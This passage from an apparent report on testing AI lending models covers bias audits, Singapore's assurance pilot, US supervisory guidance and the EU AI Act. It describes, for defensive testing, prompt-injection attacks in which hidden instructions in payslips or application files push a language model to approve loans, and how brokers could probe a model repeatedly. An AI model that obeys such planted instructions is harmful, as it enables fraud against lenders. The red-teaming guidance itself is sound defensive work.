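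*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found racial disparities and cautions against relying on prompt changes alone to remove them. It reports both how often the suggested rate differed by race and the size of the gap. A lender needs both measures. If half of the Black applicants in a test got rates 0.2 points higher than their white counterparts and the other half got rates 0.2 points lower, the average gap would be zero even though race had affected every decision.

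*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines both the decisions models make about 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applicants and the models' internal workings. The applicants in each pair differ only in whether their name is associated with Black or white people. As the title suggests, equal decisions don't prove that a model ignores race internally. A red team that finds equal approvals under one prompt should therefore repeat the test under others.

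### What banks and developers have published

Singapore has run the most relevant public programme. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers (AI Verify Foundation). Twelve of the systems extracted data from unstructured sources such as documents (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*). A permanent version opened in July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026).

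One participant was Standard Chartered, a bank whose tool drafts emails to wealthy clients. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how the accounting firm PwC tested the tool. The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two draft emails for each, and the two firms then created more, including unusual cases. PwC checked the emails for contradictions, invented facts and breaches of bank policy, such as promises about returns.

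The work took PwC about 520 hours and the bank about 100, while running the language models cost only a few hundred dollars, so a lender that wants to test more thoroughly will mostly need more skilled people. The pilot's organisers also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency.

The exercise is weak evidence about lending because the tool doesn't make credit decisions, the unusual cases were "non-adversarial", and the findings are confidential. The pilot's list of risks included "malicious use", but the bank and PwC prioritized internal policy and reputation.

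Developers have published some adversarial tests of financial models. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) describes a test in nine categories, including prompt injection. Each case paired a malicious prompt with a description of the safe response. One prompt asked why the Earth is flat, which has little relevance to lending. The testers sent the prompts directly to the model without adding outside material. This made the results easier to reproduce, but the test could not show how the model treats a hostile document.

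ClearBank, a UK bank, reports that it routinely checks its generative AI for incorrect answers, invented facts and toxic language. These checks are useful, but a model could pass them all and still follow an instruction written in a payslip.

No lender appears to have published a red-team report on a live credit system. Lenders may well have run such tests and kept the results private, since a list of weaknesses would help fraudsters and plaintiffs. Without published results, outsiders can't estimate how often hidden instructions or forged documents succeed against real lenders, or compare lenders' defences. A lender could publish how many attacks of each type it tried and how many succeeded without revealing how any of them worked.

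### How to run an exercise

US lenders have to design much of the red-teaming procedure themselves, because the supervisors' 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. For example, a lender that offers home-equity lines of up to $50,000 might use a language model to read each application file, record the applicant's income and recommend approval, refusal or review by an employee. The model's approvals would take effect automatically.

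The lender gives the team a copy of the system with invented applicants, so that a successful attack releases no money or customer data. The rules state which systems the team may touch and who can stop the exercise. The team should test the whole application, including the document upload, the model and the approval rules. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* made this a ground rule, and also required testers from outside the organisation that built or deployed the system. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of the team's instructions may affect what it finds.

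A **threat model** describes who might attack, what they know and what they can do. An applicant can upload a few documents and perhaps apply again after a refusal. A dishonest broker can submit hundreds of files and learn from the decisions, so the lender's test should allow many attempts and let the red team adapt. If the lender excludes employees from the threat model, the results don't cover fraud by employees.

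**Test cases.** The team writes down the correct behaviour for each file before the model reads it. To test hidden instructions, it can use the paired design from the mortgage audits and submit each file with and without the instruction. If the model refuses the clean file and approves the other, the instruction is the likely cause. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the team should run the clean files several times to measure how often the recommendation changes. If 2% of recommendations change when the file is the same, about six changes in 300 pairs would be expected even if the instruction had no effect.

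**Judging failures.** Here the team could record a failure if the recorded income differs from the true figure by more than 5%, or if the hidden text changes the recommendation. A simple program can check both, but written summaries need more judgement. PwC used a second language model to assess the bank's emails and compared a sample of its assessments with those of human experts. In a test of hidden instructions, the second model shouldn't see the hostile document, because the hidden text might influence its verdict too.

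Counting failures gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a false approval. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes scoring failures by their risk. Suppose nine attacks produce false summaries that would each lead to a bad loan unless an employee notices, and employees notice 95% of them. The nine attacks then cause 0.45 bad loans on average. A single attack that wins automatic approval causes one, so the lender should fix that weakness first.

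The quickest repair is to tell the model to ignore instructions in documents. This may help, but the instruction "use no bias" removed only part of the gap in interest rates, so the lender shouldn't rely on an instruction alone. Limiting what the model can do is more reliable. If the model may only fill in an income field, and ordinary software makes the decision, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a false income. The lender can then compare that figure with data it gets directly from the applicant's bank or employer, which would also catch many forged payslips.

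After a repair, the team should retest the system with new cases, preferably written by people who don't know how the repair works, because a developer can easily fix the exact examples that failed without fixing the underlying weakness. It should also rerun honest files. Bank statements and tax forms often contain instructions to customers, such as where to send a payment, which the repaired system may mistake for an attack. If it refers 2% of 10,000 honest files a month to employees, at $20 each, the reviews add $4,000 a month.

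### What zero failures in 300 attempts can show

Suppose the retest consists of 300 attempts with hidden instructions and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

If the true success rate of an attack were 1% or more, 300 independent attempts would all fail less than one time in 20. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper limit on the success rate.

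| Attempts without a failure | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The lender can use the bound to estimate a yearly loss. If 40 applications a month contain attacks of this kind, a success rate of 1% means an average of 4.8 successes a year, which would cost about $240,000 if the lender loses the full $50,000 each time. The true loss may be far lower, even zero. But if the success rate were 0.1%, all 300 test attempts would still fail about three times in four.

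The bound holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the lender will face. If the team puts each of ten hidden instructions into 30 files, and success depends only on the instruction, the team has effectively made ten independent attempts, and the bound is 26%. If the team instead spreads 300 independent attempts evenly over six kinds of attack, the bound for each kind is 5.8%. None of these bounds applies to kinds of attack that the team didn't try.

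Judging errors also weaken the result. If the judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, a test with no detected successes supports an upper bound of about 1.2% on the attack success rate.

A low success rate per attempt may also not protect a lender from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a broker who submits 200 files has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and he can then reuse whatever worked. A lender can reduce this risk by limiting repeat applications and watching for brokers whose files are often refused. It should also repeat the test when it changes the model, the prompt or the software around them, because the 300 attempts were made on the old version.

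## What supervisors and the EU AI Act ask lenders to test

In April 2026 US bank supervisors shortened their guidance on testing models and said they would not criticise banks merely for failing to follow it. By contrast, from December 2027 the EU AI Act will require AI systems that score consumers' credit to be accurate, robust and resistant to attack.

### The US guidance of 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main US text on testing bank models for fifteen years. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 21-page document with a 12-page one, known as SR 26-2.

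| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Test over a range of values, including extreme ones, and in scenarios outside ordinary expectations | Nothing specific |
| Small changes in inputs | Sensitivity analysis where appropriate, including changes to several inputs at once | Nothing specific |
| Later loans | Back-test on a period not used to build the model | Testing "may include" out-of-time tests |
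| Monitoring | Repeat many development tests regularly, study overrides, and review every model at least once a year | Check performance as products, clients and markets change, as often as the model warrants |
| Outcomes analysis | Use a range of tests, with early-warning measures from soon after release | Compare predictions with outcomes, in a form that suits the model |
| Vendor models | Get the vendor's development evidence and test results; rely more on sensitivity analysis if the code is secret | Understand the vendor's model, monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes |
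| Adversarial tests | Nothing | Nothing |

The biggest loss is in the first two rows. Even without attack software, a validator following the 2011 advice on extreme values would have had a reason to try the enormous requests that fooled BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model. The validator might not have combined them with the search's other changes.

Changing several inputs at once can reveal problems that single changes miss. Suppose a model gives an applicant a PD of 5%. Lowering her income by a tenth raises it to 5.5%, and halving her time in her job raises it to 5.6%. Making both changes would give 6.1% if the effects added up, but the model gives 11%. The bank should find out whether such borrowers default that often or the model has learned the combination from a handful of loans. The bank can run this test on a vendor's model too, because the test needs only the model's outputs.

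The 2011 text also warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good economic times, as happened to some lenders during pandemic relief. It added that a credit model can lead to costly decisions if it doesn't reflect changes in underwriting soon enough, which is roughly what went wrong with subprime mortgages. The 2026 guidance replaces both warnings with a general line about changing conditions.

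The new guidance improves on the old in places. It names out-of-time testing, which the 2011 text did not, although that text covered back-testing, which is largely similar. It also says that for some models a validator may learn more from interpretability measures or a comparison with another model than from reviewing the theory behind the design. That is sensible for a boosted-tree model with hundreds of inputs, because there is little theory to review.

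Neither the 2011 US guidance nor its 2026 revision mentions adversarial testing or discusses applicants who alter their data. The 2011 passage closest to security says only approved people should be able to change the model's code. The omission therefore predates the revision, and US supervisors could have drawn on fifteen years of experience and a good deal of published research to fix it.

### A guide that banks may ignore

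The 2011 text was also guidance, not law, but it described what supervisors expected, and banks treated it accordingly. The Federal Reserve's 2026 version states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote still allows for action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

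In effect, an examiner who learns that a bank never tested its model on later loans must now link that omission to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. This may be hard until the loans start defaulting.

A bank's size matters more under the new guidance than under the old. In *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the old text, the Federal Reserve told supervisors to apply that text as appropriate to every bank it oversaw, allowing for size and complexity. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to a smaller bank only if the bank has significant exposure to model risk, for instance because its models are numerous and complex. A community bank that buys loans scored by an outside platform with thousands of inputs might well qualify, but the bank itself will usually decide whether it does.

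The definition of a model has narrowed as well. The 2011 guidance expressly included methods whose inputs rest on expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. The 2026 guidance covers only "complex" methods and leaves out rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A hand-weighted scorecard like Earnest's could fall on either side of that line. (Earnest isn't a bank, so the guidance would not apply to it directly in any case.)

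The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance issues. It also withdrew an examiners' handbook of the same title, which was meant partly to make examinations consistent. The replacement covers models in general and contains nothing specific to credit scoring, such as how to handle rejected applicants or late outcomes, though withdrawing the 1997 guidance is easy to defend because lending has changed enormously since then.

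The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". Nearly three months later, on 9 July, the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports on a different request, about examinations of banks' computer systems.

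### The OCC's framework for generative AI

The OCC, one of the three agencies, has since addressed part of what they left out. On 4 November, its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's term for AI since an executive order that autumn.

Under the OCC's supervisory framework for AI, examiners should judge a system by what would happen if it failed, not by how advanced it is. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a vendor can change it, and that examiners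 should consider prompt injection.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. But the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that examiners still have to evaluate whether controls keep working, including through testing and independent review. A bank that has never tried a prompt injection on its own system will have less evidence to show examiners.

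The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and Legal 500 notes that other models stay under the existing model risk guidance. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read payslips and a boosted-tree model to approve loans. An examiner may ask whether a payslip could contain instructions to the language model, but nothing similar leads them to ask what happens when applicants overstate an income that nobody checks. Overstated income is probably the more common problem for most lenders.

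State supervisors have taken a more detailed approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the supervisors' umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of these are small, so the playbook may cover banks that the federal guidance mostly doesn't.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

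The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. This category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't cover loans to companies because it applies only to natural persons. Some systems in high-risk areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if they do only minor or preparatory work, but this exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which credit scoring does almost by definition.

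The Act defines AI systems as those that infer how to produce their outputs, which excludes scorecards that only follow rules written by people. A boosted-tree model clearly meets the definition. Earnest's hand-weighted scorecard probably would not have, even though the alleged harm came from it. Logistic regression, which many lenders use, is harder to classify because guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 seem to put some uses of it outside the definition.

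Article 15 contains the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The middle column below gives an example of each problem in lending.

| Duty | Example in lending | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy throughout the system's life | Concept drift | Which measure to use, and how far it may fall |
| Resilience to errors and faults, including those from other systems | A credit bureau's wrong date | How many faulty files the model must withstand |
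| Limits on feedback loops in systems that keep learning | A model refitted only to loans that it approved | Whether monthly recalibration counts as learning |
| Measures against poisoned training data | False loans from one broker | How to look for them |
| Measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes | An overstated income | Whether an applicant who lies counts as an attacker |

A provider must declare its model's accuracy measures in the system's instructions for use, but it largely chooses which measures to declare. If it declares only the AUC, it can look compliant while the model's predictions become badly wrong, as in the earlier example of concept drift. Including predicted and observed default rates in the declaration would reveal the problem.

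The article is much more explicit about attacks than either version of the US guidance. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these "where appropriate". But the duty covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A broker who probes a model with hundreds of altered files fits that description fairly well. It is less clear whether it fits an applicant who adds $15,000 to her income on a form she is entitled to fill in, and courts or supervisors will have to settle that.

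Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test, but Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance, much as Shoeibi and colleagues did in their LendingClub audit. Providers could therefore choose thresholds that are easy to meet.

### How the Act fits with bank rules

Most of these duties fall on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and user. One that buys scores is only the user, and has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls is relevant.

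A bank that follows existing EU rules on internal governance has already met most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, and has also met the user's duty to monitor. Article 15 and the risk management requirements still apply in full. National financial supervisors, who already examine the same models, will normally enforce the Act at banks. The bank assesses its own compliance before release, and no outside body checks it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

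EU capital rules already require a more specific test. A bank that calculates its capital using its own PD estimates must regularly compare predicted and observed default rates for each risk grade, and explain any grade in which defaults fall outside the expected range. The invented portfolio of 2,000 loans from the discussion of stress tests shows why testing each grade matters. The model would have passed a test of the total alone, because it predicted 77 defaults and 81 occurred, well within a 95% range of about 60 to 94. But in the group with a PD of 10%, it predicted 20 defaults and 34 occurred, above the range of about 12 to 28.

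The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards defining words like "appropriate" were late. A model already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives lenders a reason to release a new model before the deadline and then avoid changing it, which is a problem if the model begins to drift.

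CRA describes countries' approaches as increasingly divergent. Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI models under its general rules on model risk and applies to federally regulated financial institutions of every size. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in force since 2024, includes expectations for models that recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. A lender like Upstart, whose model adjusts to the economy every month, would find those expectations more useful than a general instruction to monitor, because many small updates can add up to a model that no one has validated.

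### General principles or specified tests

The argument for principles over prescribed tests is that models differ too much for one set of tests to suit them all. A single PSI threshold for every lender, for example, would miss serious changes at large banks and raise false alarms at small ones. The 2011 guidance says that any single test is rarely sufficient. A validator who has completed a required list of tests also has little reason to look for problems specific to the model.

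Heavy testing requirements can also keep good models out of use. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the old guidance was designed to limit the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. This is a fair point for credit. If validation costs $200,000 and a better scorecard would save a small bank $50,000 a year, the bank will keep the worse scorecard and continue to refuse some applicants who would have repaid.

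The opposing argument is that a bank free to choose its own tests will tend to leave out those that could reduce its lending and bonuses. The 2011 guidance noted, in a passage the agencies dropped in 2026, that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may believe the risk is low simply because the model's decisions seem to be turning out well. Both problems apply to a credit model that predicts too few defaults, because the bank approves more people and loan volumes and bonuses rise at once, while the losses arrive later.

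The other reason to specify tests is to make lenders' results comparable. Suppose one bank adds errors of 5% to its income data and reports that its AUC fell by 0.01, while another adds errors of 10% and reports a fall of 0.02. A supervisor can't tell from these figures which model is more robust. The Massachusetts settlement at least sets the frequency of testing, requiring Earnest to test its models every year.

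Politicians and officials disagree about how much pressure supervisors should apply. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, although she was concerned about security risks from AI, not credit models. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants to assess whether its guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

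The argument about incentives seems the stronger of the two, but it supports giving lenders the same tests more than it supports setting them the same pass marks. Supervisors could have every large lender compare predicted with observed defaults by score band, and rerun its recent approvals with unverified incomes cut by a fifth. If the rerun reversed 20% of one bank's approvals and 4% of another's, the supervisor would know which bank to question first. The higher figure might not indicate a problem, since that bank may lend mainly to people close to its cut-off and charge interest rates that reflect the risk.

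Banks would learn to prepare for any test that stayed the same, much as contestants did with Home Credit's stability score. Supervisors could change the details each year, as the Federal Reserve already does with the recession scenarios in its capital stress tests. Adversarial tests are harder to standardise, because banks soon train all their models to resist any published attack. For these tests, supervisors would do better to ask each bank how many attacks of each kind it tried, who designed them and how many succeeded.
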